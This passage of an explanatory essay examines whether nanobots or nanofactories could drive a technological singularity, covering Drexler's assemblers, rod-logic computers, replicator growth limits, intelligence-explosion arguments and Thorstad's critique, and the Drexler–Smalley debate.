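# Nanobot-driven singularity scenarios and the case against them

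## What are nanobots, and what are they supposed to bring about?

A nanobot is a hypothetical robot a few micrometres (millionths of a metre) across or smaller, built from parts engineered at the scale of nanometres (billionths of a metre). Since the 1980s, some futurists have claimed that nanobots could help set off a singularity, a hypothetical period in which technology changes too fast for people to predict or control. Some add that nanobots would keep people alive through it or record their minds. Nobody has built a nanobot of this kind, and scientists disagree about whether anybody could.

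### The sizes involved

K. Eric Drexler, the American engineer behind many of the ideas below, suggests picturing such sizes by imagining everything ten million times larger, according to a book review on the website Fourmilab. At that scale, a transistor on a modern chip is about as big as an iPad, and the chip is the size of Belgium. A nanometre becomes a centimetre. An atom is about two millimetres across, and a typical protein (one of the folded molecules that carry out most of a cell's functions) fits in the palm of a hand. A gut bacterium is 20 metres long, and a red blood cell is a disc about 75 metres across. A nanobot one micrometre wide would be about as wide as a bus is long, and the patient it travelled through would be taller than the Earth is wide.

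A nanobot would be tiny next to a person but enormous next to an atom. A solid diamond cube one micrometre on a side contains roughly 180 billion atoms, so building one atom by atom requires placing them very fast. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book on self-copying devices, reproduces Drexler's answer from 1986. He imagined an assembler, a molecular machine that positions reactive molecules to build other structures, including copies of itself. Its arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, so it could swing back and forth about fifty million times as often. The arm would not need to move nearly that fast. A fast enzyme already processes almost a million molecules per second, and an arm that placed one atom per motion at that rate would place as many atoms as the diamond cube contains in about two days.

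### Two things that share the name "nanotechnology"

Nanotechnology in the everyday sense exists and is a large industry. A product usually qualifies if its key features measure less than 100 nanometres, a threshold computer chips passed more than twenty years ago. Tucker's *The Singularity and Human Destiny* introduced a 2006 article by the inventor Ray Kurzweil in the magazine *The Futurist*. Kurzweil listed medical examples that researchers already had: gold particles bound to strands of DNA that test a sample for a given sequence, coloured beads that track substances through the body, and a "nanopill" with structures of 25 to 45 nanometres that carries medicine through the cell wall. None of these is a robot, and Kurzweil noted that nobody had yet made structures able to assemble other similar structures, which he called an essential step before nanotechnology could reach its promised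 potential.

That missing step separates existing products from molecular nanotechnology, the proposed ability to build things by placing molecules exactly where a design requires. (Drexler and others also call it molecular manufacturing or atomically precise manufacturing.) Today's manufacturers carve, etch, melt or mix matter in bulk, and chemists let molecules combine on their own in solution. Molecular nanotechnology would instead put each part in its place, as a car plant does. *Looking Forward*, from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to promote the subject, compares it to an automated factory with conveyor belts and robot arms, only a million times smaller and a million times faster.

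Drexler's proposed machines and more conventional research share the name "nanotechnology", which has caused a good deal of confusion. According to Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, researchers who worked on coatings, fine particles, thin fibres and advanced transistors found that interest in their work multiplied once they called it nanotechnology. Government money followed, including the multi-billion-dollar National Nanotechnology Initiative that the United States launched in 2001. But the public expected the machines in Drexler's book, which these researchers could not deliver and did not want to answer for. Drexler is an interested party, but whoever was at fault, a new drug carrier or a smaller transistor is not by itself progress towards nanobots.

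Drexler also disowned the word "nanobot", which most people by then took to mean a tiny self-copying robot that would multiply out of control and consume the world (the "grey goo" catastrophe). He had come to think that tiny self-copying machines were needlessly complex and inefficient. He proposed replacing them with the nanofactory, a stationary, desktop-sized plant in which many molecular machines build large products. He expected a 10-kilogram nanofactory to make 10 kilograms of goods in hours or less. One of his examples was a package of a trillion cell-sized medical devices, so small robots would still be made, but in a factory rather than by copying themselves.

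### How the ideas joined

The idea of runaway growth in intelligence is older than the idea of the nanobot. The British mathematician I. J. Good set it out in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an "ultra-intelligent" machine early. He meant a machine that far outdoes any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultra-intelligent machine before 2000. His argument concerns only the machine's ability to design, so it applies whatever the machine is made of.

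The other strand started with the physicist Richard Feynman, who asked in a 1959 lecture what people could do if they could arrange atoms one by one. He mentioned "mechanical surgeons" that would travel to trouble spots inside the body, though, according to The New Atlantis' *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, he admitted that he had no clear conception of how anyone would make or use such small machines. Drexler supplied a conception in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The book covered assemblers, thinking machines, healing and long life, and destruction, so it contained most of the elements of the later scenarios. In its foreword, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested that people might one day assemble trillions of nanoscale processors into intelligent machines. By October 1987, the home-computing magazine *Compute!* was already warning readers about replicators that could make human muscle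 and mind irrelevant, in a world where artificial thought ran far deeper and faster than human thought.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the singularity its modern meaning. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short magazine piece of January 1983 as his first attempt in print, but the text most often cited is his talk for a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). In it he predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it might happen: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Nanotechnology is not on the list, although popular accounts often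 present nanobots and the singularity together. Vinge cited Drexler as a guide to how far technology might go, but disagreed with him about whether people could safely confine a superhuman machine.

Much of that packaging dates from 2000, when Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an anxious essay in *Wired*, *Why the future doesn’t need us* (Joy, 2000). He treated robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology as a single danger because the products of all three could copy themselves. He also tied nanotechnology to machine intelligence. He had expected improvements in computer chips to run into physical limits around 2010, but a physicist friend told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy concluded that by 2030 people would probably be building computers a million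 times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he took to be enough for human-level machines. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely" by 2020.

Kurzweil, whose conversation with Joy in a hotel bar had prompted that essay, was optimistic about the same future. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) put the singularity in 2045 and gave nanobots a central part in it. They would scan brains from the inside, then extend them, and maintain bodies. In the article for *The Futurist*, he expected the effects of the nanotechnology revolution to be "widespread and obvious" by the mid to late 2020s. A sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), kept the date of 2045.

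### Which comes first?

These writers describe at least three different sequences of cause and effect under the same heading, and an argument against one may not count against the others.

In Joy's essay, nanotechnology leads to superhuman intelligence because molecular-scale manufacturing makes computers powerful enough to support it. Minsky suggests something similar in his remark about trillions of tiny processors. If this is the mechanism, the scenario depends on whether physics and chemistry allow the necessary molecular machines, because the process can't start without them.

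The reverse order, in which superhuman intelligence produces nanotechnology, fits Good and Vinge better. Vinge expected that once greater-than-human minds were driving progress, developments people had thought a million years away would probably arrive within a century. Nanobots might be among them. On this view, proof that nobody can ever build nanobots would rule out one thing a superhuman intelligence might do, but it would not count against an intelligence explosion.

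Kurzweil prefers a scenario in which people merge with machines. In the article that Tucker introduced, he wrote that the most important use of nanobots, from about 2030, would be to expand human minds by joining biological and machine intelligence. Here the nanobots connect a living brain to the computers, rather than preceding the superhuman mind or following from it. This version has the same engineering requirements as the others, and the devices must also work inside a living head.

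Some proponents combine the orders into a loop. Foresight Institute's *From Feynman to Nanofactories* describes nanotechnology and artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) as "mutually accelerating". Nanofactories would make computers thousands of times more powerful and cheaper, and those computers would help run software that designs new nanofactory products thousands of times faster than human teams can. The loop is coherent but more demanding than it looks, since both halves have to work and each has to speed up the other enough.

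The word "singularity" is also ambiguous. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and without it he foresaw only a glut of technology that nobody properly absorbed. Kurzweil defined the singularity by the pace and depth of change. A world with cheap nanofactories and no superhuman minds might therefore be a singularity by Kurzweil's definition, but certainly not by Vinge's.

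### The two claims as chains

It helps to write the claims out step by step, because each is only as good as its weakest step. The claim that nanobots would set off an intelligence explosion runs as follows:

1. People can build machines that place molecules to order, whether as free-moving nanobots or inside nanofactories.
2. The machines multiply, because more machines of the same kind are among the things they can make.
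3. They yield vast computing power, or better brains.
4. The resulting intelligence improves the machines and itself, and each round goes faster than the last.

In the Foresight Institute's account of the later steps, one nanofactory makes another, and the time industry needs to double its capital falls to days or less. The move from step 3 to step 4 deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Drexler observed in 2006 that computing power had grown 10,000-fold in the twenty years since his first book, while revolutionary advances in machine intelligence "continued to await new ideas". AI has advanced a great deal since then, but on conventional chips, without molecular manufacturing.

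The claim about preservation is less familiar and makes a different set of demands:

1. The machines reach every person.
2. They repair each body, or record each brain, well enough for the person to survive.
3. This happens though nobody set out to do it.

Proponents have written a lot about repairing bodies, almost all of it about deliberate medicine. The Foresight Institute imagines fleets of trillions of medical nanorobots that cure disease and reverse ageing, but engineers would design these robots for that purpose and someone would put them into a patient. Kurzweil likewise assumes a choice when he promises that people will live "as long as we choose". Vinge wrote that immortality would be achievable, but he was supposing that people could tailor the singularity to their most extravagant hopes (Vinge). When he considered a singularity that nobody could prevent or confine, he named the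 physical extinction of the human race as one possibility.

Among Vinge's sources, Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, a 1983 story expanded into a 1985 novel, comes closest to describing an unplanned rescue, but it is fiction and a weak precedent for step 3. In the novel, engineered cells become intelligent, spread out of their maker's body and absorb most of North America. The people they absorb live on in some form inside the cells.

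### What "implausible" can mean

Critics often call these scenarios implausible, which can mean at least four things. A scenario may be forbidden by physics. It may be physically possible but unachievable because no sequence of workable steps leads from present tools to the finished machine. It may be achievable but too slow to produce anything like an explosion. Or there may be no good reason to expect it, even though nobody has shown it to be impossible.

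Sceptics make different objections, and some make several at once. The chemist Richard Smalley, who debated Drexler in print in 2003, held that the machines were impossible. The physicists whom Joy consulted around 1990 left him thinking that nanotechnology might not work at all, or at least not any time soon. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that much of Drexler's analysis seems to assume that full nanotechnology would appear rather suddenly, when steady growth is the obvious alternative. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed Drexler's technical work in 2006 and took roughly the position that it was unsupported. As Drexler quoted it, the committee found that properties such as error rates and speed of operation could be calculated in theory "but not predicted with confidence".

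Defenders can seem to have answered every objection when they have answered only one. Drexler told Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making organisation, that his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) aimed to show that a range of manufacturing systems is feasible in principle, and that even in 1986 he had never claimed assemblers could build everything that could exist. If the argument of *Nanosystems* succeeds, it answers the objection from physics for the systems it analyses. It does not show how to build those systems or when they would arrive, and it gives no reason to think that greater intelligence would then keep producing still greater intelligence.

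## How could nanotechnology set off an intelligence explosion?

Suppose engineers could build the machines Drexler analysed in *Nanosystems*, leaving aside whether physics allows them. Two of these machines bear on intelligence: a computer so small and energy-efficient that computing would become almost free, and a manufacturing system that could make more manufacturing systems. Proponents base an argument for an intelligence explosion on each. Both arguments are stronger than critics tend to admit, but both are weak at the step where intelligence has to start improving itself.

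### A computer made of sliding rods

Drexler (1991) first presented much of this work in his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, with Minsky as his adviser. The computer he proposed is mechanical, like the brass calculating engines that Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century, but its rods are about a nanometre wide.

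Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, a treatise on medical nanorobots, explains how sliding rods can perform logic. One rod with a knob on it crosses another at right angles. Depending on the first rod's position, its knob either blocks the second rod or leaves it free to slide. The machine then tries to move the second rod, and whether it moves is the output, much as the presence or absence of a current is in an electronic circuit. With a few such crossings, a designer can make a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1, and NAND gates alone are enough to build every other logical function. Each crossing takes up about 16 cubic nanometres.

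A register stores one bit as the position of a tiny ball on one side or the other of a barrier. To clear the register, the machine lowers the barrier, lets the ball wander, and then pushes it back to the starting side with a spring. At room temperature, that push turns at least 3 zeptojoules (3 × 10⁻²¹ joules) of work into heat. Thermodynamics sets this minimum for erasing a bit in any hardware.

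Drexler's benchmark machine has a million gates and ten thousand registers in a cube 400 nanometres on a side. Freitas puts its speed at about a billion operations per second, ten times that of a desktop computer in 1998, and its power at 60 billionths of a watt. Each gate loses only 0.013 zeptojoules per cycle. This is below the 3-zeptojoule minimum for erasing a bit because a sliding rod erases nothing and returns most of its energy on the return stroke. The figures are at least consistent with one another. A million gates running a billion cycles a second would use 13 nanowatts, and clearing all ten thousand registers every cycle would use more, about 29 nanowatts.

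Other estimates differ a good deal. Merkle (1989), in *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10⁻²⁴ joules*, a post to an online discussion group, put the energy loss in Drexler's rod logic at about 1 zeptojoule per gate operation, nearly 80 times the later figure. Merkle, a computer scientist then at Xerox, also suggested that nearly reversible operations could cut the energy per instruction at least a hundredfold, according to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*. Because the machine is unbuilt and the estimates vary this much, they seem reliable only to within an order of magnitude or two.

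Any comparison with a modern AI chip is also rough, because the two machines perform different kinds of operation. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second using about 700 watts. A rod-logic computer would perform roughly 12,000 times as many operations per joule. The AI chips on sale in 2026 are several times more efficient than the H100, which reduces the claimed advantage to a factor of a few thousand.

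The advantage in size is larger. About 16 trillion of Drexler's rod-logic computers would fit in a cubic centimetre and perform some 10²² operations a second. They would give off nearly a megawatt of heat, which the design removes with a refrigerant flowing through branching channels at close to the speed of sound. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter 2012) cites estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. At the higher estimate, ten million of the computers could match a brain's raw processing on 0.6 watts, in a cube less than a tenth of a millimetre across.

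Freitas gives ease of analysis as one advantage of mechanical computers, but he thinks they would almost certainly be slower than electronic ones built at the same scale, because they have to move whole atoms and not just electrons. So if the design works at all, it probably understates what molecular manufacturing could do for computing.

### From cheap computing to a mind

Much of the hope of turning raw processing power into a mind rested on brute force. A programmer who does not know how to write an intelligent program might instead use a lot of computing power to search for one. In brute-force search, the computer tries large numbers of possible moves, plans or programs and keeps whatever works. In simulated evolution, it breeds a population of programs by copying the better ones with small random changes, much as natural selection shaped nervous systems.

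Hutter lists self-evolving systems of this kind among the main paths to a singularity, along with learning machines and scanned brains running as software. He attributes the optimism of the time to a belief that a single computer would match the brain's raw power within 20 to 30 years and that "software will not lag far behind".

Brute force may fail on the second half of that belief. Hutter's own example is chess. Following every line of play to the end of the game would give a perfect strategy, but no computer in our universe could do this in practice. He adds that many learning algorithms stop improving at some point, however much computing power they get. Simulated evolution also needs a simulated world that rewards intelligence over simple tricks, and nobody knows how much computing power that would take. A sugar cube full of rod logic might be enough, or it might fall far short.

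AI has since gained enormously from more computing power, which supports the brute-force intuition more than its critics expected. But those gains also depended on learning methods that people had to invent first.

Hutter quotes an argument for how machine intelligence could speed up without limit, made in 1996 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky assumed that computing speed doubles with every two years of work. When AIs of human ability take over the work, their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the ones after that take six months and three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so speed would become infinite four years after the first human-level AI. Hutter thinks physics would probably prevent infinite speed, but notes that today's computers are nowhere near the physical limits.

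The argument assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work and that all of the work is thinking. If six months of each two-year cycle were instead spent physically building and testing new chips, faster thinking would shrink the other eighteen months towards nothing, but the six months would remain. Speed would then double about every six months, four times as often as before, which would still not produce a singularity.

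A factory that could turn a new design into working hardware within hours would remove most of the six months.

### From one replicator to 69 billion

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* includes Drexler's best-known illustration of fast manufacturing, from 1986. He estimated that a simple replicator would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, including about 100 million for an onboard computer, then assumed a billion to leave a margin for error. At a million atoms per second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions.

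In ten hours, a replicator that takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself could build 36 copies. But each copy builds copies too, so the population doubles 36 times, to about 69 billion. If the machines are mostly carbon, together they weigh only about 1.4 milligrams. At the same rate, the population would reach a tonne after about 18 hours and outweigh the Earth before the end of the second day, if it had enough raw material and energy.

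Molecular manufacturing needs some such multiplication because a single machine is far too slow. According to *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, a fabricator placing a million atoms per second would need more than a billion years to build one gram.

The copying time of 1,000 seconds is less credible than the principle. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler estimated that a simpler machine, carrying out about 200 operations per second, would take about a day to build something as complex as itself. At that rate, thirty-six doublings would take five weeks instead of ten hours. Drexler also gave no method for separating the new machine from its parent without disturbing the parent's protected interior. Growth on that scale in five weeks would still far outpace any existing industry, so the slower figure does little to weaken the argument. The argument depends more on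 whether the doubling time can stay constant as the population grows.

### What would stop replicators in the wild

The worry that self-copying machines might run wild predates Drexler's book. The physicist Freeman Dyson was among the first scientists to raise it, in a 1972 lecture, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. The most careful numbers come from Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. "Ecophagy" means eating the environment, as in the grey goo scenario. Freitas worked at the time for Zyvex, a company that hoped to develop molecular manufacturing, so he was unlikely to underrate the machines. He accepted that they would work and asked how fast they could spread.

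Without any limits, a replicator of 70 million atoms that copied itself every 100 seconds could turn all the carbon in the biosphere into replicators in about two hours. Real environments would slow it down in several ways.

Machines released from a single site and drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would take about a month to cover the globe. Ten thousand evenly spread release sites would cut that to six hours, and a million sites to 40 minutes. Distance therefore gives some protection against an accident but very little against a well-equipped attacker.

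The replicators' need for energy limits them mostly to consuming living things. Natural radioactivity in rock supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while nanomachine designs typically need 100,000 watts per cubic metre or more. Living matter provides fuel as well as carbon. The biomass on an average square metre of land holds about ten times as much chemical energy as the sunshine it receives in an eight-hour day.

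Shortages of certain elements could also slow replication. The diamond-like designs of the time contained between 3.7 and 8 per cent sulphur by weight, but the human body, which Freitas used to represent living matter, contains only 0.2 per cent. This shortage might make a replicator copy itself 19 to 41 times more slowly. A shortage of nitrogen could slow some designs up to 19-fold. A careful designer could reduce the need for some scarce elements, so these figures apply only to particular designs.

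Waste heat is the most restrictive limit. The Earth can shed extra heat only by getting warmer and radiating more into space. If E is the energy the replicators release during their final doubling, the shortest time that doubling can take is

t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)

where R is the Earth's radius, T the surface temperature, S the incoming sunlight (about 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts), ε how readily the surface radiates and σ a physical constant. The expression in brackets is the heat the planet radiates at temperature T minus the heat it already gets from the sun, and the difference is all that the replicators can use. Freitas took 100 megajoules per kilogram as the likely cost of building replicators, and considered 0.1 megajoules as a theoretical best case.

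| Average surface temperature | Final doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Final doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12 °C (4 °C of warming) | about 19 months | about 14 hours |
| 27 °C | about 4 months | about 3 hours |
| 100 °C (water boils) | about 12 days | about 17 minutes |

Freitas's main result is that replicators would need about 20 months to finish if they worked slowly enough to cause only 4 °C of warming, which he considered close to the limit of prompt detection. That figure seems to count only the final doubling. By his own rule, the whole heat-limited phase lasts about twice as long as its last doubling, so three years would be closer. In the 27 °C case, heat starts to limit replication when the replicators reach 0.001 per cent of the mass of living things, and the remaining 17 doublings take about seven months.

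The right-hand column shows that heat also limits particular designs. With near-perfect efficiency, the last doubling could take minutes, but Freitas knew of no design that approached such efficiency. Even after aeons of evolution, plants use about 38 megajoules to fix each kilogram of carbon. He concluded that replicators able to eat the whole biosphere were very unlikely to arise by accident, and that vigilant monitoring would probably detect a deliberate release early.

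Grey goo still comes up in discussions of catastrophe. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James, 2015) lists it among a few plausible ways for a civilisation to destroy itself. But it has little to do with an intelligence explosion, because replicators could consume the biosphere without being intelligent.

### Factories need no free-roaming replicators

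In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued instead that rapid, expanding production does not require machines that can survive on their own. Equipment fixed in place inside a factory does not need to move about, live off natural materials or evolve. It can depend on prepared chemicals, outside power and instructions, and stop when any of these is cut off.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a molecular assembly line in which each arm does one specialised job and thousands of arms could fit in a cubic micrometre. The finished components can be used to enlarge the factory or build a second one. The factory can therefore multiply, though no single machine in it can copy itself. This removes most of the danger of grey goo, but productive capacity could still double quickly.

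How quickly nanofactories could copy themselves depends on their supply of energy and materials. At Freitas's figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram, Drexler's 10-kilogram nanofactory would need 1,000 megajoules to make a copy. Doing so in an hour would take about 280 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary house can draw. Sunlight provides at most about 10 megajoules per square metre over a working day, so a factory that doubled daily on solar power would need at least 100 square metres of perfectly efficient panels, and would have to make new panels for each copy. A few factories attached to a large grid could double in hours, but a whole economy could double only as fast as its power stations, mines and chemical plants.

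Four degrees of warming corresponds to about 10¹⁶ watts of extra heat, hundreds of times humanity's present energy use. Rod logic could do an extraordinary amount of computing with that much power, so energy limits are not a good reason to dismiss the scenario.

### Faster thinking and better thinking

Even if nanotechnology provides both cheap computers and fast factories, it may not produce an intelligence explosion. Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing power grows without limit, from an intelligence explosion, in which minds become better at achieving their goals, and either can happen without the other.

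Hutter imagines a simulated world full of thinking inhabitants. If its owner speeds up the inhabitants and their surroundings together, the inhabitants can't tell the difference and their decisions don't improve. If only the thinkers speed up, each has longer to reflect but receives less new information per thought. Hutter expects their decisions to improve, perhaps up to a limit. Noughts and crosses has such a limit, because a perfect player cannot benefit from a faster processor. He also notes that people are more intelligent than dogs without thinking faster.

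Hutter allows that intelligence in general may have an upper bound too. The formal measure he uses averages an agent's success over all possible environments. By this measure, a maximally intelligent agent exists in theory, though no computer could run it. He doubts that humans are close to the practical limit, because he sees no good argument for placing them near the top of the scale.

A mind that ran a million times faster than a person's would do a year's thinking in about half a minute. Even if it had no ideas that a person couldn't have, it could outpace every human institution at any task that needs only thought. But research usually needs experiments too, and a faster mind would spend most of its time waiting for them.

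Adding more minds has similar limits. A larger society can produce more inventions per year, and Hutter accepts that such a society, viewed as a single organism, might undergo an intelligence explosion, though he does not think it must. Ant colonies seem cleverer than ants, but he sees no clear link between the number of individuals involved in a decision and the quality of the result. Nanofactories are even less directly connected to intelligence, since they could double in number indefinitely while making only ordinary goods such as chairs.

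### How much research does computing buy?

Suppose, as an illustration, that research output is proportional to the amount of computing raised to the power 0.3. A million times more computing would then give 10^(6 × 0.3), or about 63, times as much research. An exponent of 0.1 would give about 4 times as much, and an exponent of 0.5 would give a thousand times as much. Nobody has measured the exponent for AI research in general, and it may well change as computing grows.

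A 63-fold speedup would compress a century of research into about 19 months, though it is far less than a million-fold speedup. If rod logic is a few thousand times as efficient as today's chips, the million-fold increase in computing needed to reach 63 would still require several hundred times as much electricity. With the same exponent, the efficiency gain alone would speed up research only about tenfold.

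The larger difficulty is that the jump rod logic offers cannot be repeated many times, because once a gate's parts are a few atoms wide, there is little left to shrink. Hutter describes an "inward" explosion, which makes a fixed amount of matter compute better until no better arrangement exists, and an "outward" one, which turns more and more matter into computers. Molecular manufacturing would achieve much of the possible inward improvement early on. After that, growth would depend mainly on better software or on more matter and energy.

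### Thorstad's case for doubt, and a reply

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that growth in machine intelligence would keep accelerating until machines were many times more intelligent than people. He grants that machines may reach human-level intelligence and does not claim that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible.

This assumption is stronger than it may appear, because ordinary exponential growth is often too slow to produce an intelligence explosion. Many proponents therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, multiplies a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. As a caution, Thorstad cites a 1960 population model that fitted the growth of the time but led to an infinite number of people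 in 2026.

He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he has several reasons to expect growth to slow. One is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s the same amount produced less than one. Another is that a process with many parts can go only as fast as its slowest part allows. Eliminating nine tenths of an algorithm's running time makes it only ten times faster. Nanofactories could ease some of these bottlenecks, but any one they couldn't ease could still limit growth.

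The physical constraints Thorstad cites come mainly from the chip industry: overheating, the cost of new plants, and transistors only about ten atoms across. In the nanotechnology scenario, logic that uses less energy would reduce the heating and self-expanding factories might lower the cost, but the size of atoms would still be a limit.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises more slowly than computing does. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

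This is the weakest part of his case. The survey dates from 2022, before much of AI's recent progress. The result also depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with a 400-point lead corresponding to odds of about ten to one, so when a rating rises steadily, the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Hutter shows that a change of scale can also make a modest improvement look infinite. Describing the growth of intelligence as "linear" or "exponential" therefore means little unless the units are tied to what a machine can do.

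Thorstad is more persuasive when he answers the arguments for an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If that were always true, each gain in intelligence would lead to another. Chalmers supports this by comparing Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than an average person and designed a computer, with the average person, who designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this shows, at most, what happened at one moment near the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many people at least as intelligent as Turing also designed no computers. Bostrom cited a steady doubling of computing capacity under roughly constant design effort, but the effort had grown enormously. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity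 of chip research fell 18-fold, and the industry kept up the pace by spending far more on it.

The best reply accepts that returns diminish. A commenter on Riley Harris's Effective Altruism Forum summary of Thorstad's paper pointed to work by Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) on economic growth. In standard growth models, growth can become hyperbolic even as ideas get harder to find, provided that AI can do most economically useful tasks and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. More output then funds more researchers, whose ideas raise output again. This loop is weak with human researchers because a richer society does not automatically have more children.

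A small model shows why this can work. Suppose that research output grows as C to the power a, where C is the amount of computing, and that the research needed for each further doubling of computing grows as C to the power b. The growth rate of computing is then proportional to C to the power (a − b), so growth speeds up if a is larger than b and slows down if a is smaller. Chip history gives a crude value for b. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies capacity about three million times, and an 18-fold fall in research productivity over that range makes b about 0.19. If a is 0.3, an invented value, growth accelerates slowly, with a million times more computing making the growth rate about four times higher. If a is 0.15, growth slows down. Diminishing returns therefore do not settle whether growth accelerates, because a modest change in the unknown value of a can reverse the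 result.

A defender of Thorstad's paper replied in the same discussion that the paper was about machine intelligence, not economic growth, and that a jump to a higher growth rate is different from a rate that keeps rising. The first point has some merit, since an economy that grew tenfold in a decade might contain no mind much superior to a human one. Another commenter questioned the bottlenecks because researchers work around them. If data run short, for example, they can look for methods that need less data or use computing to generate more. That seems right for many obstacles but doubtful for those that involve waiting for physical processes.

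Nanofactories would be an excellent way to meet one of the two conditions in the growth models, that output can become more AI workers, because they could turn raw materials into computers in days or hours. They would not meet the other condition, which is software that can do a researcher's job. Cheap computing helps people find that software only to the extent that brute force works. If the software came first, from research on ordinary chips, molecular manufacturing might speed up an explosion already under way. Without it, the factories would produce a very large number of very fast computers but no intelligence explosion.

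## Does physics allow the machines these scenarios need?

Both routes to an intelligence explosion work only if physics allows the machines they need. Drexler and Smalley argued about this in public from 2001 to 2003 and agreed on very little. A few years later the physicist Richard Jones, then at the University of Sheffield, had a more useful exchange with two of Drexler's allies, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle. Jones's objections have proved harder to answer than Smalley's, though only Smalley claimed that the machines were impossible.

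### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. Reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 got him interested in nanotechnology, and he became a leading advocate of public funding for it. But in September 2001 he wrote in *Scientific American* that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world". Freitas and Merkle quote his two reasons in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

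One of Smalley's two objections to assemblers was the "fat fingers" problem. In an ordinary chemical reaction, he wrote, between five and fifteen atoms move together in a space no more than a nanometre on each side. He thought an assembler would need a separate manipulator, or finger, for each atom. But fingers are made of atoms too, so there isn't room for enough of them. His other objection was the "sticky fingers" problem. The atoms of a finger would bond to the atom it was carrying, so the finger often couldn't release it in the right place.

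Drexler and several colleagues published a rebuttal later that year, and Freitas and Merkle give much the same answer in their book. Many reactions involve only two molecules, so one can sit on a surface while a single tool brings in the other. The atoms inside each molecule don't need separate fingers to hold them, because bonds to their neighbours already keep them in place. If there is too little room around the tool, chemists could make blocks of 10 to 100 atoms by ordinary means, and the machine could join them.

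Despite stickiness, a tool can release its cargo if the cargo binds more strongly to the workpiece than to the tool. Some reactions will not meet this condition, but a designer needs only a useful set that do. Freitas and Merkle point out that the ribosome, the cell structure that links amino acids into proteins in the order a gene encodes, has neither problem.

Drexler pressed the point in an open letter, writing that he had never proposed "Smalley fingers". *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reproduces this letter and the three that followed. Smalley accepted that a device working like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry without such fingers. The Foresight Institute later claimed that Smalley had conceded the central scientific issue. That claim is too generous to Drexler, who co-founded the institute, because Smalley had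 a better argument still to make.

### Does precise chemistry need water?

Smalley agreed that a robot arm could push two molecules together and make them react, but he expected the wrong reaction most of the time. The atoms have to pass through a particular sequence of arrangements to form a given product, and pushing from one or two directions gives little control over that sequence. An enzyme controls it by surrounding the molecules with a large, precisely shaped group of other atoms.

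He therefore argued that an assembler using tools like enzymes would need water and could make little beyond the "meat and bone of biology". Living things don't make silicon crystals, steel or copper. An assembler that worked without water, he said, would need a kind of chemistry that has "eluded us for centuries".

Drexler replied that nanofactories would contain no enzymes. Molecules in a solution meet by chance and at every angle, but in what he called "machine-phase" chemistry, conveyors and arms would bring together only the chosen molecules at the chosen angle, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Molecules held in position would collide in the best orientation more than a trillion times a second. Other groups of atoms, fixed around the reaction site, could serve the same function as an enzyme's pocket. For well-chosen reactants, he expected a million operations a second, as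 reliable as switching in a digital computer.

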